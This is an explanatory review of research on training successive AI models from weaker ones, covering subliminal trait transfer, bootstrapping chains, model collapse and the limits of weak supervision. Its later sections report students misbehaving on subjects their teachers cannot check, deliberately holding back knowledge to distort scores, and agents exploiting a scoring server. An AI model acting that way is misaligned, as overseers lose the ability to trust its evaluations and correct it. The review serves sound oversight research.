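Cloud and colleagues prove a general version for neural networks. Suppose teacher and student start from identical parameters, and the teacher's training changes them by a small step *d*. On an input *x*, the teacher's outputs then change by about *J*(*x*)*d*, where the matrix *J*(*x*) records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one step towards those outputs under squared error, the direction of its step is E[*J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)*d*]. The dot product with *d* shows whether the two models moved the same way:

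*d* · E[ *J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)*d* ] = E[ ‖*J*(*x*)*d*‖² ] ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are. Unless the product is zero, a small enough step also makes the student better at what the teacher was learning.

If the two models start from different parameters, their outputs already differ in many ways unrelated to the trait. Those differences dominate the student's update, so the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem also covers only one tiny step on complete outputs, whereas the experiments used many steps on filtered text. It therefore makes the effect plausible but doesn't predict its size.

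The experiments on OpenAI's models fit this account. Cloud and colleagues tried every pairing of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. Each model could pass an animal preference to a copy of itself, but only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 reliably passed one to each other. According to an OpenAI developer, those two share an initialisation and the mini and nano versions don't.

### The steering-vector explanation

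The theorem leaves open what the student learns, and why preferences for some animals pass between models more easily than others. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trace most of the effect to a single direction in the model's activations. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Blank's team calculated one for cats by running the same prompts with and without an instruction to love cats and averaging the difference in activations.

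They then tested whether this vector caused the trait to pass to students. When they removed it from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote numbers, the students acquired almost none of the trait. When they dropped the instruction and added only the vector, the students still acquired the trait. Training also gave each student its own vector, closely aligned with the teacher's, and undoing the student's change in that direction removed more than half of the trait.

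This explains why some traits don't pass from teacher to student. For four of the 16 animals tested in a Qwen model (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the vector directly never made the model name the animal, and students didn't learn to name it either.

It also suggests why a model rarely passes on traits to a different model through numbers. Adding a "cat" vector makes a model talk about cats, but it also has side effects peculiar to that model, such as making certain numbers slightly more likely. The filter removes the talk of cats and leaves the side effects. A copy of the model can best reproduce them by learning the cat vector, but in a different model that vector has different side effects, so learning it doesn't help. In line with this, Blank and colleagues found that a model's own vector helped it predict numbers written by a copy of itself, but that OLMo's vectors made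 it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

The account isn't complete, since the student's vector didn't reproduce the whole effect in Qwen. The preference also passed only when the researchers used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. When they trained all the parameters of three open models, no preference passed. Another paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), makes the same point. However, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did get a preference to pass with full training, in a model with 160 million parameters. LoRA seems to make the effect easier to produce, but it isn't essential, so training all of a successor's parameters doesn't rule the effect out.

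### How reliable is the effect?

Other researchers can no longer repeat the main experiments exactly, because OpenAI has withdrawn the fine-tuning service those experiments used. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment on open models instead. They confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, found a weaker one in Gemma3-4B, and found almost none in Ministral-8B, for reasons that are unknown.

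The effect also varied by trait. Qwen students of a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named Trump as their favourite politician about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. Replacing numbers with chess moves weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

Qwen normally declined to name a favourite politician in 20–25% of its answers, but it declined less often after training on the politician data. This side effect matters more for safety, because it means a student can lose some of its caution as it picks up a preference.

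A successor may also acquire a trait related to its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much the student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers rose when the teacher favoured one of them. In 678 of 900 cases, the probability of another answer, often a similar one, rose more than that of the teacher's favourite. For instance, a teacher that favoured emerald raised the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". A developer who knows about a flaw in the older model should therefore test the successor for related flaws too.

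### Traits that pass between different models

Hidden transfer is much stronger when the teacher and student share a starting point, but Tang and colleagues show that it can happen without one. They trained small open models on number sequences from teachers that favoured a particular animal, and compared them with control students. The percentages below are the share of training runs in which the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control did.

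| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| 160M and 410M Pythia models | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gains between different models are real but small, and in Pythia the largest gains often needed so much training that the student became worse at ordinary text. A shared start helped less in OLMo models, where the median gain was 9.6 points when teacher and student started from the same model and 2.5 points when they had different initial parameters and training data.

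On-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities, gave different results. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that mentioned in passing how much people love bears. The students then wrote continuations of ordinary text, and a filter removed any mention of bears. The preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student picked up more of the preference than it did from a teacher built on its own base model. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8B parameters, but picked up little from any of them. Transfer from smaller to larger models is the direction that matters for a successor, which is usually larger than its teacher.

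Most of this transfer is easier to explain than the owl result. Even if the text never mentions bears, the teacher gives the word "bear" a higher probability wherever an animal might come next, and the student copies that. When Tang and colleagues left 43 animal words out of the loss, in a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, almost none of the preference passed from the 160M model to the 410M one. Some of it still passed when teacher and student came from the same model. A developer who distils from probabilities therefore can't rely on filtering the text alone, and has to know what the trait is to leave out the right words.

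### What this means for successive generations

The risk of inheriting a hidden trait depends on whether the successor starts from the same base model as its teacher. If it does, even carefully filtered text could pass the trait on. Teacher and student often share a base model within a generation. For example, earlier checkpoints of Nemotron-4 340B and GLM-5 taught later ones from the same pretraining run.

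A successor pretrained from scratch doesn't share the older model's starting parameters, so it should pick up little of the older model's character from filtered solutions or code. It can still inherit any trait that shows in the text, and training on token probabilities can pass on a preference that the text doesn't show. In experiments with small image classifiers, Cloud and colleagues found that a student with different initial parameters could learn subliminally if it had first learned to imitate the teacher's starting model. A successor pretrained on an older base model's probabilities might become similar enough to that model for the same thing to happen, though nobody seems to have tried this with language models.

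Two of these experiments used real models from successive releases. Animal preferences passed in both directions between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through numbers, and Tang and colleagues passed a preference for bears between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models through token probabilities. In both experiments, the researchers planted a simple preference and then ran a small distillation of their own. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a trait that arose by accident in a finished model carries over to the successor its developer trained. Most of this research also covers only one step from teacher to student, as *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) points out.

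### Looking for a trait nobody has named

A developer can test a successor for known flaws, but it could also inherit a trait that nobody thought to look for. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find such a trait when teacher and student share a base model. The teacher writes several datasets on different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. The copies learn different skills, but a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change all of them in much the same way.

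The method is therefore designed to detect a change that is consistent across datasets, even if it is small. Suppose three datasets move the model by 9, 1 and 5 in a direction that represents a skill, and by 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8 in one that represents the trait. The average movement is 5 for the skill and only 1 for the trait. Dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.5 for the skill and 50 for the trait, so the trait now scores higher.

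The developer can then remove the change in that direction, or exaggerate it to see what the model starts to talk about. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, Egan and colleagues recovered planted animal preferences without being told what they were, and suppressed them with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. But the method always produces some direction, even when there is no trait to find, so a person still has to judge what it means. The method could also miss a trait that the teacher's tasks depend on, such as a habit of cutting corners that helps a model pass coding tests.

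## Do the gains hold up over a chain of generations?

The gains hold up in some settings. In a method called bootstrapping, each model trains a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next teacher. These chains have beaten a single step of weak-to-strong training on chess puzzles but have done slightly worse on maths problems. A developer that always uses its current model to help train the next one is building such a chain, and NVIDIA's repeated rounds on Nemotron-4 had the same form.

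### Bootstrapping with and without amplification

Bootstrapping is an old idea in AI alignment, which Burns and colleagues trace partly to the researcher Paul Christiano. The idea is that people could align a system only slightly more capable than they are, use it to align a smarter one, and so on.

Christiano's proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, alternates between two steps. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of many copies of the current model, for example by splitting a long program into sections and having each copy check one. In distillation, a new model learns to give the team's answers by itself. Copies of the new model are then used in the next round of amplification.

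The forum post *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* describes weak-to-strong training as the same scheme without amplification. With amplification, the student copies a team, which should give better answers than one model, so even a perfect copy would improve on the previous model. A student that perfectly copies a single teacher gains nothing, so any improvement has to come from what each student learned in its own pretraining, or from something else the developer adds between steps, such as a filter or a verifier.

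### When several small steps beat one large one

Suppose a teacher scores 40, and three successively larger models have strong ceilings of 60, 80 and 90. If a step has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of *R*, the student's score is

teacher score + *R* × (ceiling − teacher score).

Suppose the first teacher scores 40 and three successively larger models have ceilings of 60, 80 and 90. If each model teaches the next and each step recovers 60% of the gap between the teacher's score and the student's ceiling, the first student scores 40 + 0.6 × 20 = 52, the second scores 52 + 0.6 × 28 = 68.8, and the third scores 68.8 + 0.6 × 21.2, or about 82. If the first teacher trains the largest model directly and this recovers only 20% of the gap, that model scores 40 + 0.2 × 50 = 50, far below what it reaches through the chain.

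With the percentages swapped, the chain rises from 40 to 44, then to 51.2 and then to about 59, while the single jump reaches 70. Bootstrapping is therefore most useful when PGR falls sharply as the gap between teacher and student widens.

Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping, in which each model learns from the labels of the one before, on chess. They put two intermediate models between the first teacher and the final student. The final student's accuracy kept rising as the gap between it and the first teacher grew, whereas it levelled off when the first teacher's labels trained the student directly. The largest students benefited most from bootstrapping.

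In preliminary tests, training through a chain of models gave only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. On those tasks, the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR) stayed roughly constant or rose as the gap between supervisor and student grew, so large jumps were no less efficient than small ones.

Under the formula, a chain still has some advantage when PGR is constant, because each new teacher is better than the last. But on reward modelling that advantage would be hard to see. If the first teacher scores 60%, the successive students have ceilings of 64%, 68% and 72%, and PGR is 10% at every step, the chain ends at 62.2%, compared with 61.2% for a single jump from the first teacher to the last student.

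### Filtering the labels at every step

A chain can do better if the developer improves the teacher's labels before passing them on. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did this with their trust functions, which use a teacher's activations to predict whether its answer is correct. For chess, they trained the trust function on moves they had marked right or wrong using known solutions. The teacher then chose moves for new puzzles, and the student trained on the 50,000 puzzles whose moves the trust function rated highest.

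A trust function was better at telling right moves from wrong ones when it read the teacher's activations at the end of the answer than at the end of the question. Given one right move and one wrong move at random, it scored the right one higher 96% of the time when reading at the end of the answer, compared with 74% at the end of the question. Reaching 96% took 50,000 marked examples. With 1,000 the figure was 84%, and with 100 it was 76%.

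The first teacher, a 0.6B Qwen3 model, solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles, but about 95% of the moves the filter kept were correct. At a 6.9% success rate, the teacher would have to attempt roughly 690,000 puzzles to produce the correct moves the filter kept. The filter therefore needs a very large supply of puzzles, which is one reason the researchers chose chess for their chain.

The chain ran from the 0.6B model up to a 14B one. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles each student solved.

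| Source of the student's labels | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the 0.6B teacher, unfiltered | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain, unfiltered | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| One step from the 0.6B teacher, filtered | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Chain, filtered | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Correct solutions | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

With filtering, the chain's lead over a single step grew from 1.5 points for the 4B student to 4.1 for the 14B student. Without filtering, the lead was only one point by the end of the chain. A single filtered step from an 8B model that had not been through the chain brought the 14B student to 46.1, so about half of the 4.1 points came from having a larger final teacher.

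The filtered labels beat correct solutions probably mainly because of which puzzles the filter chose. When the researchers kept the puzzles that the filter had chosen in a single step but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the 14B student scored 43.6, almost the same as with the teacher's moves. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but this doesn't fully explain its success, since choosing puzzles of similar difficulty without the filter didn't help the 14B student. A chess program also rated many of the supposedly wrong moves above the official solutions.

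This is the best evidence that gains can build up over a chain, but the chain also relied on information from outside the weak teacher. Each new teacher needs its own trust function, which has to learn from puzzles with known solutions. Filtering makes the labels much better than the teacher's unaided play, so it accounts for some of the amplification. The result also comes from one game and one family of models. In single-step chess tests with OLMo2 models, filtered labels brought a 13B student to 41.5, well short of the 54.5 it reached with correct solutions.

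### Chains that did worse than a single step

In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested chains without such a filter. They used Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5B to 14B, on school and competition maths problems. Only the 0.5B model was trained with reinforcement learning. It was the teacher for a larger model in on-policy distillation, and the best checkpoint of that student was then the teacher for the next model.

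All eight chains did worse than a single step from the 0.5B teacher to a student of the same final size. Five chains used ordinary on-policy distillation. The other three used the teacher's policy shift, which is the change that reinforcement learning had made to the teacher's probabilities.

| Student | Ordinary, one step | Ordinary, chain | Policy shift, one step | Policy shift, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
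| 3B | 61.4 | 60.4 | 65.3 | 64.5 |
| 7B | 72.7 | 70.0–71.3 | 75.0 | 74.0 |
| 14B | 77.7 | 76.8 | 79.9 | 79.4 |

The differences are small. With 6,300 test problems, a score near 75% has a standard error of about half a point, and each result comes from one training run. Any single difference could be due to chance. It is less likely that all eight are, although some of the chains probably share their early steps. Either way, the results are strong evidence against a large benefit from bootstrapping here.

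The chain's PGR was lower at the second step than at the first. The 0.5B teacher scored 39.8, and the 1.5B student it taught reached 53.0. Reinforcement learning on the 1.5B model itself gave 63.6, so the first step recovered 55% of the gap. The 1.5B student then taught the 3B model, which reached 60.4 against a ceiling of 73.6, recovering 36%. Teaching the 3B model directly from the 0.5B model recovered 64%.

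A student that outscores its teacher isn't necessarily a better teacher. The 1.5B student outscored the 0.5B model by 13 points but taught the 3B model slightly less well. Bao and colleagues suggest that a higher-scoring teacher helps only if it offers new capabilities. Much of the 1.5B student's lead probably came from its greater size and better pretraining, and the 3B model was already ahead on both. The 3B model lacked the effect of reinforcement learning, which it could get more directly from the 0.5B model.

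In another of their experiments, a 3B teacher partway through reinforcement learning scored 66.0, compared with 63.6 for a fully trained 1.5B teacher. But a 7B student reached only 73.8 with the 3B teacher, compared with 77.5 with the 1.5B one. A developer choosing a teacher from several older models should therefore consider how much each gained from post-training, as well as how well it scores.

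The teaching method mattered far more than the number of steps. When the researchers first fine-tuned the 14B student for one epoch on solutions written by the 0.5B teacher, its score fell by 32 points, to about the teacher's level. Even after on-policy distillation, the student's best score was 19.4 points lower than without the fine-tuning. If each model in a chain learned from the previous model's written solutions, they could all stay near the level of the first.

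*Bootstrapped On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar problem when all the models are the same size. An improved model with an average accuracy of 23.15% taught a fresh copy of the original model, which reached only 19.44%. In another test, the researchers put the improved model through a further round of learning from a copy of itself that could see the reference solutions. The improved model's accuracy fell to 3.33%.

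Bao and colleagues also warn that a chain could amplify a teacher's biases or unsafe behaviour while accuracy improves, though there is little evidence on how likely this is.

### Applying several policy shifts in turn

A developer could also have several older models teach the same successor one after another. Feng and colleagues tried this with Direct-OPD, their method of using a teacher's policy shift as a reward. They trained a Qwen3-1.7B student for 300 steps with the shift from JustRL-1.5B, then for another 300 with the shift from QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B, which had been trained on different data and by a different process. From the student's results on AIME 2024 and 2025, they concluded that it could combine what the two teachers had learned.

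The second shift was useful by itself, raising a fresh copy of the student from 49.1 to 59.0 on AIME 2024. But no control student spent all 600 steps on the first shift, so it is hard to tell how much of the later progress required a second teacher. The experiment also covered only one student and one order of the two shifts.

This arrangement avoids a weakness of the maths chains because each shift comes directly from a model that went through reinforcement learning, rather than from a student that learned second-hand. But it doesn't test succession over generations, because the student never became a teacher and the second teacher was well ahead of it from the start.

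### Model collapse

Repeated training on models' outputs can also make each generation worse than the last, a problem researchers call model collapse. According to Xie and Hu's *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), common patterns become more common, rare ones disappear, and the output grows more uniform. The damage can appear within a few generations, and performance on rare subjects declines early.

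Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose a word makes up 1% of real text, and each model in a chain learns word frequencies from just 100 words written by the model before. The chance that the word is missing from those 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model that only counts words would then give it a probability of zero, and no later model could recover it. Other words disappear in the same way until only one remains. Each word's expected share stays the same across generations, so its chance of being the last one left equals its original share. Xie and Hu give the same result for language models trained only on synthetic data, where all the probability eventually falls on a single outcome.

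Real language models learn from far more text and can generalise to words they have rarely seen, so they would lose variety much more slowly. But errors can also arise because a model cannot represent the true distribution or because its training does not find the best fit. Developers can speed up the loss of variety by sampling at a low temperature, which removes unusual answers from the next model's training data.

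Fresh real data can stop the decline. If a fraction *λ* of each generation's training data comes from the previous model and the rest is real, a word the previous model no longer produces still appears in the training data. With *λ* at 0.8 and a true frequency of 1%, the word makes up 0.2 × 1% = 0.2% of that data, so the next model can start to learn it again.

A similar calculation shows how errors build up. Suppose each model makes a new error of size *e* and also inherits a fraction *λ* of its teacher's error. In the worst case, where all the errors point in the same direction, the total approaches

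*e* + *λe* + *λ*²*e* + … = *e*/(1 − *λ*).

If *λ* is 0.2, the total never exceeds 1.25*e*. If *λ* is 0.8, it can reach 5*e*, and if *λ* is 1, it grows by *e* every generation without limit. The loss-mixing coefficient *α*, the weight on matching the teacher during pretraining, has much the same effect, which is another reason to keep *α* low when each model will teach the next.

According to Xie and Hu, several studies found that collapse was less severe when developers added synthetic data to the real data than when they replaced the real data with it. The share of real data also has to stay high enough, and the safe level depends on the task. Xie and Hu also report that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that larger models can be more vulnerable. These findings are easier to reconcile if "collapse" includes milder harm, such as smaller gains from additional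 training data, which they list among its signs. Real data can prevent a runaway decline and still leave some of this milder harm.

The weak-to-strong chains differ from a fully synthetic loop because each student starts from its own model, pretrained on a large amount of human text. This may be why the maths chains fell only about a point behind a single step. A developer that pretrains each successor on human text has the same protection.

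That protection could weaken as older models' writing spreads across the web. The forum post points out that if a successor's pretraining text contains a lot of its teacher's output, it may be easier for the successor to imitate the teacher than to improve on it. Developers could try to filter out such text, and Xie and Hu describe proposals to watermark models' outputs so that later filters can recognise them.

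## What can these experiments not show about supervising a more capable model?

The experiments cannot show that people will be able to supervise an AI system more capable than they are. To get from "a weaker teacher improved a stronger student" to "weaker supervisors can align stronger systems", five more premises have to be true:

1. The student learned the task from its weaker teacher and nothing else.
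2. The method works when nobody has the correct answers.
3. A superhuman system's knowledge is as easy to draw out as the knowledge in today's tests.
4. Human mistakes affect a student in the same way as a small model's mistakes.
5. A student that scores better on tasks also has the values its overseers wanted, and isn't hiding what it knows.

No experiment so far meets all five conditions. We can learn from the papers where the supervision came from and who had the answers, but the other conditions depend partly on what future systems are like.

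### Where the supervision came from

The basic experiment by Burns and colleagues comes closest to the problem of humans supervising a more capable model, because the student could learn the task only from the teacher's labels. In most of the later work on successive models, the student also had a more reliable source than those labels.

In the pretraining experiments by Lu and Liu, students with weaker teachers did best when they learned mostly from real text. People overseeing a superhuman system would have no equivalent of that text, since nobody has written down what a superhuman expert would say.

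In OPRD, the teacher only rescales what the student learns from a verifier. Park and colleagues point out that the verifier and the student's own capacity therefore determine how good the student can become. Overseers who had a reliable verifier would need weak-to-strong generalisation much less.

In Direct-OPD, the student learns from the change that reinforcement learning made to a smaller model, so it needs no verifier of its own. Overseers could perhaps train a small model on problems they can check, then use the resulting change to train a larger model on problems they can't. But Feng and colleagues tested the method on competition mathematics, where every answer can be checked, so we don't know whether the change would help on problems that overseers can't check.

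Burns and colleagues tried a simpler version of this idea, which they call easy-to-hard generalisation. They trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, rated below a cut-off between 800 and 1300, and tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or higher. The training did not improve the models' performance on the hard puzzles and sometimes made it slightly worse. On language tasks, training on only the easiest 30% of examples worked well, but the difficulty labels came from GPT-4, and errors in them could have inflated the result.

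### Who has the correct answers

Researchers use correct answers to train the weak teacher, to choose methods and settings, and to score the student. People supervising superhuman work would have no correct answers to help them choose a method or check whether it had worked.

Even if researchers had used an answer key only to decide when to stop training, performance gap recovered (PGR) would have risen by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and by more on the language tasks.

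The PGR of 0.97 that Wen and colleagues reported depends on correct answers even more, because their AI agents searched for methods by submitting predictions to a server that scored them. Capping submissions prevented cheating only when the cap was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Testing on unfamiliar problems didn't expose every shortcut either, because in maths and coding some methods that exploited accidental patterns in the data also scored well on problems that were harder or came from a different source.

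Wen and colleagues reasonably defend this kind of research by arguing that if someone finds a general method on tasks with known answers, developers could then use it on tasks that nobody can grade. This requires the method to transfer, and the one they tried on Claude Sonnet 4 brought no measurable gain. Anthropic could detect this failure only because it had a test with known answers, and without one it might have believed that the method worked.

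Overseers could look for signs of success that don't require knowing the correct answers. Burns and colleagues suggest that the right behaviour should be consistent across related questions, come naturally to the model, and differ from the teacher's where the teacher is wrong. These signs would help rule out some failures. But a student that always gives the popular answer can be perfectly consistent, and Li and Cai's examples show that the same predictions can be an improvement or a mistake depending on which answers are correct.

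Another option is "sandwiching", in which people with less expertise supervise a model and people with more expertise check the results. The weak supervisors are real humans, and their results can still be checked against correct answers, but only while some experts are more capable than the model.

### How easily the knowledge comes out

Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining text contained questions similar to some in their tests, such as simple science questions. They call this problem pretraining leakage. A student pretrained on many good human answers may need little more from its teacher than an indication of which task to do. A superhuman system might instead have learned some of its abilities through reinforcement learning, without human demonstrations, and those abilities could be harder to draw out.

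Burns and colleagues used images to test whether weak-to-strong generalisation depends on such leakage. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled images, so neither had seen examples of the task. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted by subject. The researchers kept each student's pretrained network fixed, trained a linear classifier on its features using AlexNet's labels, and tested it on another 10,000 photographs.

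AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 0.58. The other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42.

A weak teacher can draw out knowledge that its student never saw anyone express, which partly answers the worry about leakage. The answer is only partial because a linear classifier on fixed features has limited freedom to copy its teacher's mistakes. People also invented the ImageNet categories and can easily recognise most of them, so the test doesn't cover ideas that no person has had.

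The usual explanation of the effect is that weak labels steer a student towards the best behaviour it saw in pretraining. The researcher Abram Demski argues in the forum post *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* that, if so, the best of the pretraining data should be roughly the limit of what weak labels can achieve, which in many fields means the level of top human experts. Demski allows that a model might exceed this limit by generalising in its own way, but we would then be relying on tendencies of neural networks that may not resemble human thinking.

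*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) provides some of the most direct evidence on this point, because one of its experiments used people as the weak supervisors on a task that pretrained models already do far better. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the one the man wrote. Prompting the model with labels from people left much of its ability hidden, and the post-training that companies give their commercial models did not bring out its full ability either.

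The paper's method uses no outside labels. It searches for a set of labels that are consistent with one another, where the model can predict each label from the others. It worked on the blog task but did no better than chance when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because the model did not already associate mentioning the sun with a better poem. A method like this can find only concepts that are already prominent, or "salient", in the model.

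Even when the model represents the truth, something else may be more salient. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that use either no labels or labels only for much easier tasks. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning instead. On school maths problems, the methods did worse when the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions.

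Canavan and colleagues argue that standard tests are too easy in other ways. They usually contain equal numbers of right and wrong examples, and every question has an answer. In real monitoring, almost all examples may be harmless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 computer scripts are malicious. The confidence loss in the original experiment, which assumed that half the answers were "yes", would treat 500 scripts as malicious, including at least 490 safe ones. Burns and colleagues say that the proportion should come from the teacher's predictions when the classes are uneven, but a weak teacher could easily misjudge how common a rare class is. If it flagged 50 of the scripts, at least 40 of them would be safe.

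No method that Canavan and colleagues tried did reliably well under any of these conditions, and combining methods helped only partly. They didn't test weak-to-strong training, but it also depends on the right concept being the easiest for the student to find.

### How human mistakes differ from a small model's

What a person would say may be one of the most salient concepts for a model trained on human writing. Suppose overseers label 1,000 programs as safe or unsafe, and their only errors are approving 50 programs with flaws too subtle for them to notice. Training then favours a student that predicts what the overseers would say, which can match all 1,000 labels, over one that correctly reports whether each program is safe, which will disagree with 50.

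The large models in these experiments were not trained specifically to imitate small models, whereas future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. The finding that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes may therefore not hold when the teachers are human. Burns and colleagues call this problem imitation saliency. In early tests with artificial errors, the confidence loss could help even when the errors were easy to imitate, which is a modest reason for hope.

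Demski expects that a strong enough student will eventually copy its teacher, even when the teacher is also a model. The forum post compares this to a modern computer imitating an old games console, which takes far more processing power than the console had. A student that is only somewhat stronger than its teacher may be unable to copy it exactly, but a much stronger one could. Human teachers should be especially easy to copy, because human writing makes up most of the student's pretraining text.

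Demski's proposed remedy is to limit how much the student can learn from a weak teacher. The student might only double the odds that a label is right, for example from 2:1 to 4:1 (67% to 80%), instead of treating the label as certain. With enough labels, the student would still come to believe whatever the teacher kept repeating, since ten doublings turn odds of 1:99 into about 10:1. Demski would therefore also cap the labels' combined effect. If each label had half the effect of the one before, together they could add up to at most two doublings, which would raise odds of 1:99 to 4:99, or about 4%.

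The cap would keep the student from learning the teacher's persistent mistakes, but also from learning surprising things the teacher had right. Someone would have to decide in advance how far to trust the teacher. Demski acknowledges that the details are unfinished and that the proposal offers no extra hope of superhuman performance.

### When teacher and student make the same mistakes

A student may also repeat a mistake because its own best answer is wrong too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models get the same questions wrong beyond what chance would produce. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they should both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. If they are both wrong on 5%, they are both right on 85% and match on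 90%. That is (90 − 82)/(100 − 82) = 44% of the way from chance to perfect overlap. The paper's measure also accounts for the probabilities the models assign to answers and whether they chose the same wrong answer.

The researchers then had four small models teach three larger ones on 15 language tasks. Students gained much more where they and their teachers made different mistakes (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain). This was partly because similar models also tended to be closer in accuracy. Controlling for the accuracy gap weakened the correlation to −0.35, which was still significant.

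The experiment also distinguished between knowledge that the teacher elicited and knowledge that it passed on. The student trained on the teacher's labels correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the teacher got wrong but the student could get right after training on correct labels. It also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the teacher got right but the student got wrong even after training on correct labels. So elicitation explains much of the gain, but the teacher also passed on some knowledge, which the usual strong ceiling leaves out. Students closed about 46% of the gap to the usual ceiling, but only 33% of the gap to one that also includes the teacher's knowledge.

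Among 130 openly available models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend continues, models will be less able to correct one another. We can't tell from this trend how closely human and model mistakes will match. People might have an advantage as teachers if they make different mistakes from models, but Goel and colleagues cite earlier work in which image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like people's.

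### From scores to values

Most of these experiments measured whether the student gave the right answer, but overseers also need to know how a system will behave when nobody is checking. Even the reward modelling task measured only how well a model predicted people's preferences, and Burns and colleagues didn't use the resulting reward model to train a chatbot. A chatbot trained that way learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including anything it scores highly by mistake, so a fairly accurate reward model could still produce bad behaviour.

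Few experiments have tested values directly, and those were small. In the pilot study by Ye and colleagues, a student recognised unsafe requests slightly better than its teacher did. But in one of their examples, both models failed to recognise an unsafe request and answered it.

Overseers may also see only part of the student's behaviour. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) reports that when training goals conflicted, strong students behaved well on subjects their weak teachers knew but tended to misbehave on subjects the teachers didn't know. The problem grew as the gap in ability widened. Putting a model of intermediate strength between teacher and student helped somewhat.

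The researchers describe this as intentional deception. The same pattern could arise without any intent, because a teacher's guidance is poor on subjects beyond its competence. Either explanation is bad for oversight, since checking only the subjects within that competence would make the student look better than it is.

If a student deliberately held back, its overseers couldn't easily tell whether it was hiding knowledge or lacked it. Holding back could also distort PGR, which assumes that training on correct answers reveals everything the student can do. Suppose the teacher scores 60, the taught student 70, and the student's true best is 90. The PGR should be 10/30, or 0.33. If the student held back and scored only 75 after training on correct answers, the PGR would be 10/15, or 0.67. Training on correct answers makes holding back difficult, but overseers can't train the student this way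 on tasks where they don't have the answers.

Burns and colleagues didn't test student models that had an incentive to conceal knowledge. Demski still considers the research relevant to alignment because human values are a clear case where nobody has accurate labels. But Demski doesn't think progress in this research would necessarily solve alignment.

### Critiques and debate instead of labels

One response to these problems is to ask less of the weak supervisor. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model comments on a strong model's answers instead of supplying labels. A comment might be that a condition is missing or that a special case needs checking, and the strong model then revises its answer. A person could make such comments without being able to solve the problem.

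In a test on 60 AIME problems, a 1.7B critic that could solve only 40% of the problems raised an 8B model's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems. With a 3.8B critic, a 14B model's score rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

Some of the IFEval gain probably came from giving the strong model a second try. With 16 attempts, it followed the instructions at least once in 77.8% of cases without critiques and 90.8% with them. When the researchers deliberately reused critiques that had led the model to change a correct answer to a wrong one, the figure was still 88.0%. They didn't test the strong model revising its answers without a critique. On GPQA Diamond, the content of the critique mattered more, and the worst critiques removed the whole gain.

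Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model to answer as well without a critique as it did with one. But they kept a critique for training only if the revised answer was correct, so someone still had to know the answers, even though the weak model no longer had to.

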